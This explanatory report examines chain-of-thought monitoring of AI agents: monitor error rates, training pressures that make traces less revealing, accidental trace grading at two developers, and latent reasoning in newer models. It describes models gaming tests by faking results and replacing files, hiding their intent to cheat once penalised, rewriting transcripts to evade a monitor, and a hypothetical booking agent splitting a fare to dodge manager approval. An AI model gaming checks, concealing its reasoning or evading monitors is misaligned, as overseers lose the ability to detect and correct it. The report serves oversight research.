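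This position makes sense for a developer that wants to flag suspicious sessions for someone to review. It suits a regulator less well if the regulator wants to use a trace as evidence of why an agent did something, because the trace's accuracy is then in dispute.

### Where faithfulness and monitoring part ways

If faithful traces always led to successful monitoring, testing one would be enough. Two case studies by Li and colleagues suggest otherwise.

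In the first, DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download, analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with the written step of identifying a flaw, then suppressed that pattern. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The written step also disappeared from 13 of the 27 traces that had contained it. The statistics are borderline, but they give some reason to think that the written step was connected to the model's computation.

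The researchers then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. They matched the human grade 42% of the time, whereas answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. Tests with two other models gave similar results, and across all three the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. All three jurors accepted an incorrect analysis in which DeepSeek-14B described a memory overflow caused by null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text. The overflow was impossible because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

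Two humans who graded the same material agreed moderately well, so the evidence was usable, but the jury of models didn't use it well. An overseer who blamed the traces might ask the developer for longer ones, when a better monitor would have helped more. Newer models would probably make better jurors than the ones in this study, the strongest of which was GPT-5.4.

The other study had the opposite result. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions along with a claim that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. The model chose the expert's option on 112 of the 398 questions. On a balanced set of 22 cases, a monitor got a perfect score at identifying those in which the claim had changed the answer. But every changed answer in this set was wrong and every unchanged one was right, so anyone with an answer key could have done as well without reading the traces. The researchers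 also tried seven methods of finding a compact part of the network where the claim took effect, and none worked. Most of the traces, 73%, mentioned the expert, but a mention doesn't show how the claim influenced the model, so it remained unknown whether the traces were faithful.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured both properties on the same models. They trained three small models to reason in fewer words, using several methods and settings. For faithfulness, they checked whether reading a model's trace on one question helped another program to predict the model's answer to a similar one. The measure is the gain in accuracy from the trace, as a share of the largest gain possible:

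gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A predictor that is right 60% of the time without the trace and 72% with it gains 12 percentage points out of a possible 40, for a score of 0.30.

Faithfulness on this measure fell in 11 of the 15 settings, but monitorability mostly held up, except under very heavy compression. Much of the fall came from the models becoming less consistent. Before the training, one model based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on the patient's glucose level, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. Afterwards, its traces still stressed glucose, but its answers for the same kind of patient varied from one try to the next. Detecting that a model has deferred to a user's opinion is easier, because a single sentence in the trace can be enough.

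An auditor should therefore ask which property a developer has tested. Evidence that a monitor catches agents deferring to their users doesn't show that the traces would explain a disputed decision.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

A developer can also measure monitorability directly, by giving a monitor some of an agent's records and checking its conclusions against the truth. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a suite of evaluations for doing this, from the research paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. The suite has 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 test environments.

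- **Intervention** tests change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the agent.
- **Process** tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to work out which steps the agent took.
- **Outcome-property** tests use behaviour that researchers can check independently. On a coding task, for example, they may know whether the agent cheated, and they ask whether the monitor can tell.

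Intervention tests come closest to what Ruth's employer needs, since it already knows that the agent split the fare and wants to know why.

The researchers varied what the monitor could see, and in almost every setting a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. This is the evidence for the last condition in Davies and Bearman's chain, and it suggests that overseers who get only an action log are at a disadvantage. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a newer model's traces were harder to monitor than its predecessor's on the same suite. In a separate test, where researchers told the model to carry out sabotage and hide it, monitors that could see its actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning, so an overseer with a choice should ask for both the actions and the reasoning.

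Longer reasoning made agents easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". An outsider can't impose this choice after the agent has run, but a regulator or a large customer might ask for it in advance.

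Asking the agent about its work afterwards also helped the monitor. The researchers asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the agent still had access to its original reasoning. The monitor learned more from the new reasoning the agent wrote before replying than from the reply. Investigators can use the same method if they have the full record and can still run the same model.

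The results varied by subject, and scores were very low on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI also warns that models may recognise a test and behave differently, so the results may not carry over to real use.

### One score for two kinds of error

A monitor can miss harmful behaviour, and it can flag harmless behaviour. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. OpenAI's suite combines them in a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as a simple product:

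g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0. One that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell for certain which individual answers the hint changed. Suppose an agent picks a certain option 20 times in 100 without a hint and 80 times in 100 with one. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 80. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 48 of those 80 answers, the adjusted true positive rate is 48/60, or 80%, on the most favourable assumption that the hint changed all 48. But the agent could have given as many as 20 of those 48 answers anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 28 of the 60, or 47%. *Learning to Be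 Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds of this sort.

Chance can also distort the score. In one OpenAI test, models appeared to become harder to monitor as training went on. Guan and colleagues looked again and found that the models had largely stopped doing what the test was meant to detect, so the monitor scored low because there was little left to detect. OpenAI now leaves out results where the effect of an intervention is too small to separate from noise.

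A combined score can also make a large difference in detection look smaller. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared agents that received an indirect nudge with agents that received an explicit instruction to act on it. In one setting, the explicit instruction raised the detection rate by 46 percentage points but raised the combined score, g-mean², by only 0.33. The combined score rose less partly because the monitor also flagged agents that had discussed the instruction but not followed it.

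### Ten thousand alerts

The two rates don't matter equally to the people who read the alerts. Suppose a monitor with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.99 reviews one million agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its g-mean² is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, which looks excellent.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
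| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, about one in 112, point to harmful sessions. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about 42 forty-hour weeks to read them all. A small office that had time to read 500 alerts chosen at random could expect to find four or five of the harmful sessions.

If the rates are swapped, so that the monitor catches 99% of harmful sessions and correctly clears 90% of harmless ones, the score is still 0.891. But there are now 100,089 alerts, about ten times as many, and only nine more real cases among them. Keeping the original true positive rate of 0.90 and raising the true negative rate from 0.99 to 0.99991 increases the score only from 0.891 to 0.900, but it cuts the number of alerts from about 10,000 to about 180, half of them real. An overseer with three staff could manage the smaller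 number but not the larger one.

Anyone relying on a monitor therefore needs both rates, with the true negative rate given to several decimal places, and an estimate of how common the harm is. Small tests can't measure the true negative rate that precisely. A monitor with a true negative rate of 0.999 has more than a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes in a test on 1,000 harmless sessions.

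A second monitor could reduce the number of alerts by checking the first one's. If it had the same error rates and made its errors independently, about 181 alerts would remain, 81 of them real. But monitors that read the same persuasive text may well make the same mistake, as all the jurors did over the impossible memory overflow. OpenAI's follow-up questions might work better because they produce new evidence, and a developer can save them for sessions that already look suspicious.

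Ranking the alerts also helps. In the system OpenAI describes for its own use, only the highest-priority alerts page the security team. The ranking therefore affects how well the monitor works, because a real case ranked low may wait a long time before anyone reads it. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms are also less of a problem when software can handle them without a person, for instance by making the agent retry a step. This works only while the agent is running, so it cannot help a regulator who receives the records a month later.

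Alerts are much more likely to be real when an investigator starts from a complaint. Suppose an airline's fraud report narrows the search to 200 sessions, 20 of them harmful. The same monitor, which flags 90% of harmful sessions and correctly clears 99% of harmless ones, would flag 18 harmful sessions and about two harmless ones, so roughly nine alerts in ten would be real. But someone would first have to identify the 200 sessions covered by the complaint.

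## How training pressure changes what a trace reveals

A monitor's measured error rates hold only while the agent keeps writing the kind of trace the monitor was tested on. Further training can change the trace without changing the behaviour. For example, an agent can keep cheating but stop writing the remarks that gave it away. The monitor then raises fewer alerts, which anyone counting alerts could mistake for better behaviour.

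Training can change what a trace reveals through what researchers call optimization pressure, meaning any training signal that rewards or penalises what appears in the chain of thought. The pressure is direct if the developer grades the trace itself, and indirect if the developer grades something else and the trace changes as a side effect.

### How a penalty teaches concealment

Suppose the developer of Ruth's booking agent trains it further by reinforcement learning. The training software awards 10 points for a trip booked within the hour and nothing otherwise. An agent that asks a manager to approve the £262 fare gets an answer in time on two attempts out of five, while splitting the fare into two smaller payments avoids the approval rule and always works. The developer has noticed traces in which the agent mentions this workaround, and decides to deduct 8 points whenever a monitor finds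 such a remark.

In one batch of ten attempts, the agent asks a manager in five and succeeds in two of those. In the other five, it splits the fare. In four of these it gives the reason in the trace, but in the fifth it happens to write only that it is comparing prices.

| What the agent did | Attempts | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a manager | 5 | 4 | 4 |
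| Split the fare and wrote why | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Split the fare without writing why | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole batch | 10 | 7 | 3.8 |

A common training method compares each attempt's score with the batch average, then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Without the penalty, every attempt that split the fare scores 3 points above average, so training encourages open and silent fare-splitting equally. With the penalty, open fare-splitting scores 1.8 points below average and asking a manager scores 0.2 above, as the developer wanted. But the attempt that split the fare silently scores 6.2 points above average, so after enough batches most attempts will resemble it.

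This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone or knowing that a monitor exists. One attempt left out the reason by chance, and training produced more attempts like it.

The agent learns silence from the penalty only because it can split the fare without writing about it. If silent attempts succeeded only three times in ten, as they might in a task that needed long written planning, they would average 3 points, and the agent would score higher by asking a manager.

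### The OpenAI experiment of March 2025

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed the effect in a frontier reasoning model during its training on coding tasks. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* (2025), the model was rewarded when its code passed automated tests, and an older model, GPT-4o, monitored its traces.

The model exploited flaws in the tests. When asked to write a complicated test function, it worked out that nothing checked the contents and wrote one that only returned "true". In another task, it used a command that ended the program early and reported success. In a third, it had to work around pandas, a widely used data-analysis library, so it built an empty imitation and replaced 19 project files with dummies until every test passed. Two cheating strategies spread to nearly all the training environments, and the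 researchers had to repair the flaws by hand.

While the researchers put no penalty on the trace, the model often wrote out what it was doing, and the monitor could detect its intentions more clearly from the trace than from its actions. When the researchers began to penalise traces that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out but kept cheating, and the monitor could no longer detect it.

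Fixing the task reward is better than penalising the remark. If the booking agent's developer gave no reward for split purchases, the agent would score zero for splitting a purchase whether or not it said so in its trace. But the developer first has to find out about the split purchases, often from the trace. Penalising the remark therefore destroys the evidence the developer needs to fix the reward.

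*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) lists four later studies in which pressure from a monitor also made traces less informative. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test that suggests repeated feedback makes a large difference. Anthropic gave the model transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught, and asked the model to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to notice. After a single attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still flagged every type of cheating often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model could revise up to ten times and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the types below that threshold. The test involved no training, and Anthropic calls the second condition unrealistically hard because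 the company doesn't train against this monitor. A developer that did would give its model the same kind of feedback many more times.

### Which rewards cause hiding

In some experiments of this kind, the trace stayed readable and informative even when researchers rewarded or penalised it. Max Kaufmann and colleagues offered an explanation in their 2026 paper *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*.

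One analysis divides the total reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the trace. The output reward shapes the model's computation, because the model has to do whatever work leads to a high-scoring output, while the trace reward shapes only the words in the trace. Whether the trace still reveals the computation then depends on whether text that earns a high trace reward can also describe the work that earns a high output reward.

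- **In conflict.** No trace can do both. The developer of the booking agent penalises any mention of avoiding approval, but avoiding approval is what earns the 10 points. An accurate trace costs 8 points, so training moves the words away from the work.
- **Orthogonal.** At least one trace can do both. Suppose the developer takes off 8 points for traces without numbered steps. The agent can write "Step 2: pay in two parts so that nobody has to approve it" and still collect all 10 points. The rule changes the look of the trace but not what a monitor can learn from it.
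- **Aligned.** The words that score well also improve the work. If the developer gives points for each correct step in a calculation, writing the steps out helps the agent to reach the right total.

Kaufmann and colleagues classified pairs of rewards in advance by whether they conflicted, then trained models on them in two settings. In a coding task, the monitor had to spot reasoning about planting a hidden flaw, and in the other task, a model had to track a coin through a series of flips. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. The category depends on details such as how strict a length limit is. The limit in the coin task was severe enough to affect more than style, pushing the model into abbreviations that a reader could no longer understand.

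Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to learn. Models start with a strong tendency to write out their reasoning, and overcoming it takes a lot of training. This could explain why traces stayed informative despite a penalty in some earlier experiments, since the researchers may have stopped training before the model learned to hide anything. A short experiment that finds no damage to traces is therefore weak evidence about a training run thousands of times longer.

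The scheme also has a practical weakness. To classify a pair of rewards, a developer has to know what behaviour the output reward actually encourages. A developer that had never noticed split purchases might think a rule against discussing approval limits just keeps traces on topic, and classify it as harmless.

### Pressure from rewards on the output

Training can change a trace even if graders never see it. The simplest way is spillover, where training that discourages a phrase in the final answer also discourages it in the trace, because the same model writes both. If graders mark the booking agent down whenever its messages to customers mention approval limits, it may stop mentioning them in its reasoning as well. Jacob Drori and colleagues reported in 2025 that supervising outputs can obscure a chain of thought, and Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues reported in 2026 that this effect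 can carry over to tasks outside the training.

Spillover might matter more than direct grading in commercial models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* includes one writer's informed guess that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the trace than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training on outputs. His reason is that Claude doesn't separate thinking from answering very sharply and sometimes thinks in the answer.

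Yan and Hewitt found that a faulty reward on the output can be enough to leave a trace uninformative. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point and gave both the same prompts. One model in each pair received a correct reward and the other a reward for something the prompt did not ask for. There were three tasks:

- In the length task, the prompt set a maximum number of words, and the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it.
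- In the judging task, the model scored two answers that people had liked equally. The faulty reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini over one from Claude.
- In the coding task, the faulty reward went to programs that passed some of the tests but not all of them.

Across three base models, those trained with the faulty reward cheated in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for those trained with the correct one. Although nobody had penalised the traces, a monitor reading them flagged only 18% of the attempts that cheated. In the length task, models discussed staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor did only slightly better overall. It did no better on the judging task, because the traces there rarely mentioned which company's model had written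 an answer.

These results seem to conflict with the OpenAI experiment, in which an unpenalised model wrote openly about its cheating. The difference is probably how much reasoning the cheating required. To build a fake pandas library, a model has to study the tests and plan several steps, and it does that work in its trace. Training can instil a habit of favouring Gemini without the model ever working out that this is rewarded. On the length task, an untrained model that continued from the cheating models' traces exceeded the limit about as often as one that continued from traces that openly stated the aim. The cheating models' traces helped produce the long answers, mostly by listing many topics to cover, but a monitor could not have found the reason in them.

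The set-up makes the problem look somewhat worse than it would be in practice, because the monitor saw the prompt and the trace but not the answer, and anyone with the answer could have counted the words. The judging task is more worrying, because a single verdict in favour of Gemini looks reasonable and the bias is visible only over many cases. The task also resembles preference tuning, in which developers train a model on judgments about which of two answers is better. If the people or programs making those judgments share a bias, a model can learn it without ever mentioning it.

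### Length limits, documents and inherited habits

Shorter traces cost less to generate, so developers have a commercial reason to reward them. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length as one way reinforcement learning could harm monitoring, because they give a model an incentive to write less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained small models to reason in fewer words, and their results suggest that moderate limits may do little damage.

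Training documents, as well as rewards, can affect what a model's traces reveal. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found that models trained on documents describing a monitor wrote less revealing traces, although such documents were far more concentrated than they would be in ordinary training data.

Developers often begin teaching a new model to reason with examples written by an older one. If the older model had learned to leave things out of its traces, the new one may do the same, even if nobody grades its own traces. A developer could therefore fix a fault in its training software and still pass the effects on to new models.

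The developer's own decisions are a slower form of pressure. Staff read traces, find misbehaviour and change the training until they no longer see it, which can select for models that misbehave less visibly. Anthropic says it reduces this risk by keeping its monitors' verdicts from ever becoming a reward. When a monitor finds a problem, the company says, staff write a separate test for it and train on data separate from both. Outsiders cannot verify this, because the separation exists only in the company's procedures.

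Nobody has a settled estimate of the combined effect of these pressures. OpenAI measured monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs of 2025 and found no material loss, and even a gain in the early steps, though it cautioned that two runs were only two data points. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability, which is how well a model can change the content or style of its trace when told to, fell quickly with more training after the initial stage. This was encouraging, because a model that can reshape its trace on request might also be able to keep things out of it. But by November, a larger OpenAI study had found that controllability could also rise. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could raise it, and the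 researchers expect traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. They acknowledge that controllability is only a stand-in for monitorability, but the later study is the better guide to current models.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

By 2026 the leading developers knew that grading traces was risky, and at least two of them had done it by mistake.

Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 report that a technical error had let its reward code read the reasoning traces in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Preference models, which score text by how much people would like it, saw some of the traces. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic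 says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning. It found that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its trace with a paraphrase, which is evidence against encoded reasoning in that subject, but this test can't detect whether the model has learned to leave things out of its trace.

According to Redwood Research, this was at least Anthropic's second independent accident of this kind. An earlier fault exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, but they were concentrated near the end of training, where they may have had more influence.

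OpenAI made its own disclosure in May 2026, in a post by Micah Carroll and colleagues called *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The company had built a system to detect this kind of mistake, run it over past training, and found that some of its graders had been able to see the chain of thought of the model being trained. These graders are language models that read a transcript and score it. Several released models were affected, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

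OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. It offered three kinds of evidence, which Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses in detail.

OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could see the trace with those of graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference. But the comparison was fairly coarse. Two graders that both lack the trace can disagree because their instructions differ slightly. If they did so 3% of the time, nobody would notice an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the trace.

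Second, the models' monitorability scores stayed roughly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Third, OpenAI graded traces on purpose in a series of experiments. All but one used more graded samples than any released model had received. These amounts of grading did not substantially change the properties the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood's reviewer found this persuasive for those properties but noted that other properties might change faster.

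The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about the affected models. The remaining concern is about rare remarks. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, which were 1.5% of the total, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be 15 trajectories per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the probability that the training had suppressed anything so alarming at perhaps 3%.

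If training pressure led a model to stop mentioning a goal in its reasoning trace, monitoring might still work when it was most needed, because the model would probably still write out a plan if it tried to do something complicated and harmful. But the developer would lose early warnings that could have revealed a problem with the model before it acted.

The amount of training is the hardest thing to judge from outside. The reviewer supposed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were in affected trajectories, and the trace changed the grader's score 1% of the time, the pressure would equal training on 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more than almost any published experiment has used to study how fast reinforcement learning damages a trace. OpenAI knows the true figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

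### What outsiders could have known

Before the disclosure, outsiders had few ways to find out whether OpenAI had graded its models' traces. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues had released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite and the code for calculating the score. But the score hardly changed during the affected training, so even a perfect replication would not have revealed the mistake. Reading raw traces would not have settled the question either, because a trace without a suspicious remark looks the same whether the model had nothing to hide or had learned to leave the remark out.

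Even specialists could tell little from outside about whether a company had trained on its models' traces. In its criticism of Anthropic, published before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping traces out of training. Redwood had reasonable evidence for this, since OpenAI's models still described their misbehaviour quite freely and it had heard that staff were working hard to avoid the mistake of training on traces. But it was wrong about at least some of the models.

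A regulator with the power to question OpenAI might have done no better, since the company itself seems to have learned of the problem only when it scanned its old runs. An honest answer given a few months earlier could have been false. The regulator would have needed the exact text that the graders received. Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random samples of it would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error. The arithmetic supports this, provided that the inspector knows what to look for:

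| Share of samples in which the grader saw the trace | Chance that 100 random samples include at least one |
|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | over 99.9% |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 fault) | 1% |

An inspector would need to check about 46,000 samples for a 99% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.01% of them. Software could do this better than people. Redwood proposes altering only the trace in random samples, then checking whether the reward changes. If it does, part of the grading depends on the trace. Either method requires access to the developer's training system, which customers and incident investigators don't normally have.

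Outsiders still depended on OpenAI after the disclosure. Redwood saw a draft of the post and at first could not evaluate its main claims because crucial facts were missing. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions, but the reviewer thought the final version would not convince a reader who suspected the company of choosing its evidence selectively.

Outside access has since widened a little. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement for six evaluators to spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting oversight and whether a monitor could detect the relevant reasoning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will receive code, datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning runs with the available traces and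 rewards. By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about how much of this Apollo would get. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's Alex Meinke said OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope as part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer, which covered the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and that Apollo could ask for more. Grading errors at OpenAI and Anthropic affected only a small share of training, and Anthropic's occurred in three kinds of task, so evaluators who see only part of a run could easily miss one.

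## Models that reason with less visible text

A model's reasoning traces could reveal less even if the developer keeps them away from every grader, because the model no longer needs to write as much. More of its work then happens in its activations, between one token and the next. Researchers call this "latent reasoning", meaning multi-step computation that never becomes text.

### How a model can do more work per token

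Every transformer does a little latent reasoning. If each layer counts as one step, a model with L layers can carry out at most L dependent steps before writing a token, and up to about L × T steps if it writes T tokens.

The simplest way to reduce how much reasoning a model writes out is to build a larger network with more layers, which allow more steps per pass. Better training can have a similar effect without extra layers by making each step accomplish more. A model that has learned a shortcut doesn't need to write out the longer method, just as someone who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 doesn't need to add up twelves on paper.

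A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes its activations through some or all of its layers several times before it emits a token. This gives it some of the benefits of a deeper network without the extra weights.

A model with a latent chain of thought reasons without writing out its steps. As *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) describes, the model reads the prompt and then, instead of choosing a word, feeds its final layer's activations back in as the next input. It repeats this a set number of times, then writes its answer in ordinary text.

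The table shows how much a model would have to write during a calculation of 1,000 dependent steps. It assumes that the looped models repeat all their layers.

| Design | Steps per pass | Passes needed | Tokens written along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layers | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| 200 layers | 200 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 layers, looped twice | 200 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 layers, looped ten times | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
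| 100 layers, latent chain of thought | 100 | 10 | 0 |

These are best cases for the model, since no real network uses every layer perfectly. Still, they show that a little looping makes a model no harder to monitor than adding layers would, while a lot of looping could let it reason without a written trace.

A latent reasoning chain, which isn't written in words, can also carry far more information than text from the top of the network back to the bottom at each step. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. If the activations consist of 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, one latent state could hold up to 80,000 bits.

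Developers have a reason to want latent reasoning, because a short latent chain costs less to run than thousands of written tokens. Results from Ferreira and colleagues suggest that it can keep most of the benefit of written reasoning. On school maths problems, a small model got 25.5% right with no reasoning and 61.9% with written reasoning. Two kinds of latent chain scored 55.5% and 56.1%, keeping more than four-fifths of the gain without producing any readable reasoning.

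### What OpenAI has confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. That week the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. The person said the technique improved the model's performance but also meant it would reveal less of its thinking, according to the story as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the launch.

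OpenAI disputes the report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The company agrees that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but says this was not intentional. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.

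If GPT-4 could perform 100 steps per pass, Astra could perform at most 200, and a calculation of 1,000 steps would still require at least four written tokens. This limit rules out anything like the last two rows of the table. It doesn't settle whether Astra loops its layers, because a model could loop a few and stay within the limit. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats a small amount of recurrent depth as acknowledged by OpenAI, but Pachocki's statement doesn't mention the technique.

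Pachocki's statement eased some critics' concerns. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, wrote that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. Others worried more about later models, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who feared that developers would scale up the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in activations. The limit doesn't rule this out, since it describes only OpenAI's models at the time.

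Outsiders would also have trouble noticing such a change. Customers get the same kind of text from a heavily looped model as from any other, and nobody outside OpenAI can count the steps behind each token. Outsiders have to infer the number from how the model behaves in tests.

### Early measurements, March to July 2026

One such test measures controllability, a model's ability to change its trace on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain relevant words, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score was the share of traces that followed the instruction.

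Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 (Shivam, *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*). The models usually understood the instruction, and many noted in their traces that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score only slightly.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. But it said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and it promised to publish them for future frontier models.

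Two months later, AISI published its forecast, for which Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities and reviewed the research literature. They considered five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations, the design of its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest about itself. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention.

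Some evidence emerged in July that models sometimes write very little reasoning before the actions that matter most to an overseer. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and caught all five cheating, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports. Models control how much reasoning they write before an action, and some had written almost nothing about the step that got them caught. AISI didn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

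### Astra's traces in September

Controllability was much higher by September. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI gave scores for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

These figures are not directly comparable with those from March, which did not separate traces by length. Long traces are harder to control than short ones, and Astra writes shorter traces, so a simple average would have mixed the effect of length with other differences between the models. Comparing traces of similar length avoids this, but it may understate the practical difference, because Astra can often do the same job in a shorter, more controllable trace.

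In one of its examples, OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol still discussed possible answers in their reasoning traces. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. Its trace was readable but contained nothing about how it had reached the answer.

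Astra could write about a mug in its trace because it didn't need the trace to recall a name. Tomek Korbak, who works on the problem at OpenAI, found that across several generations of models, controllability was strongly correlated with the ability to work without a trace. One would expect this if a model can freely rewrite only the text it doesn't depend on.

OpenAI also tested Astra without asking it to change or hide anything, using the monitorability suite it had used for earlier models. Astra scored lower than Sol at most trace lengths, even when the monitor could also see its actions. This was mainly because Astra's traces were short, and sometimes empty or nearly empty, so the evidence in them was missing or weaker. In three of the tests, including one on sabotage, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote longer traces.

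Longer traces didn't solve the problem on two other tests, one involving destructive actions and the other health questions in which a patient had offered an opinion. When the testers changed the situation, Astra's answers shifted, but the rationale in its trace looked independent of the change. Asking for more text would not help a reader much in these cases, because the trace doesn't faithfully reflect what influenced the answer.

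Astra's wording also made it harder to monitor. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by getting around a constraint, Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as a normal way to organise code. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. In Ruth's booking, a model like Sol might write that two payments avoid the manager, while one like Astra might write that the luggage goes on a separate bill.

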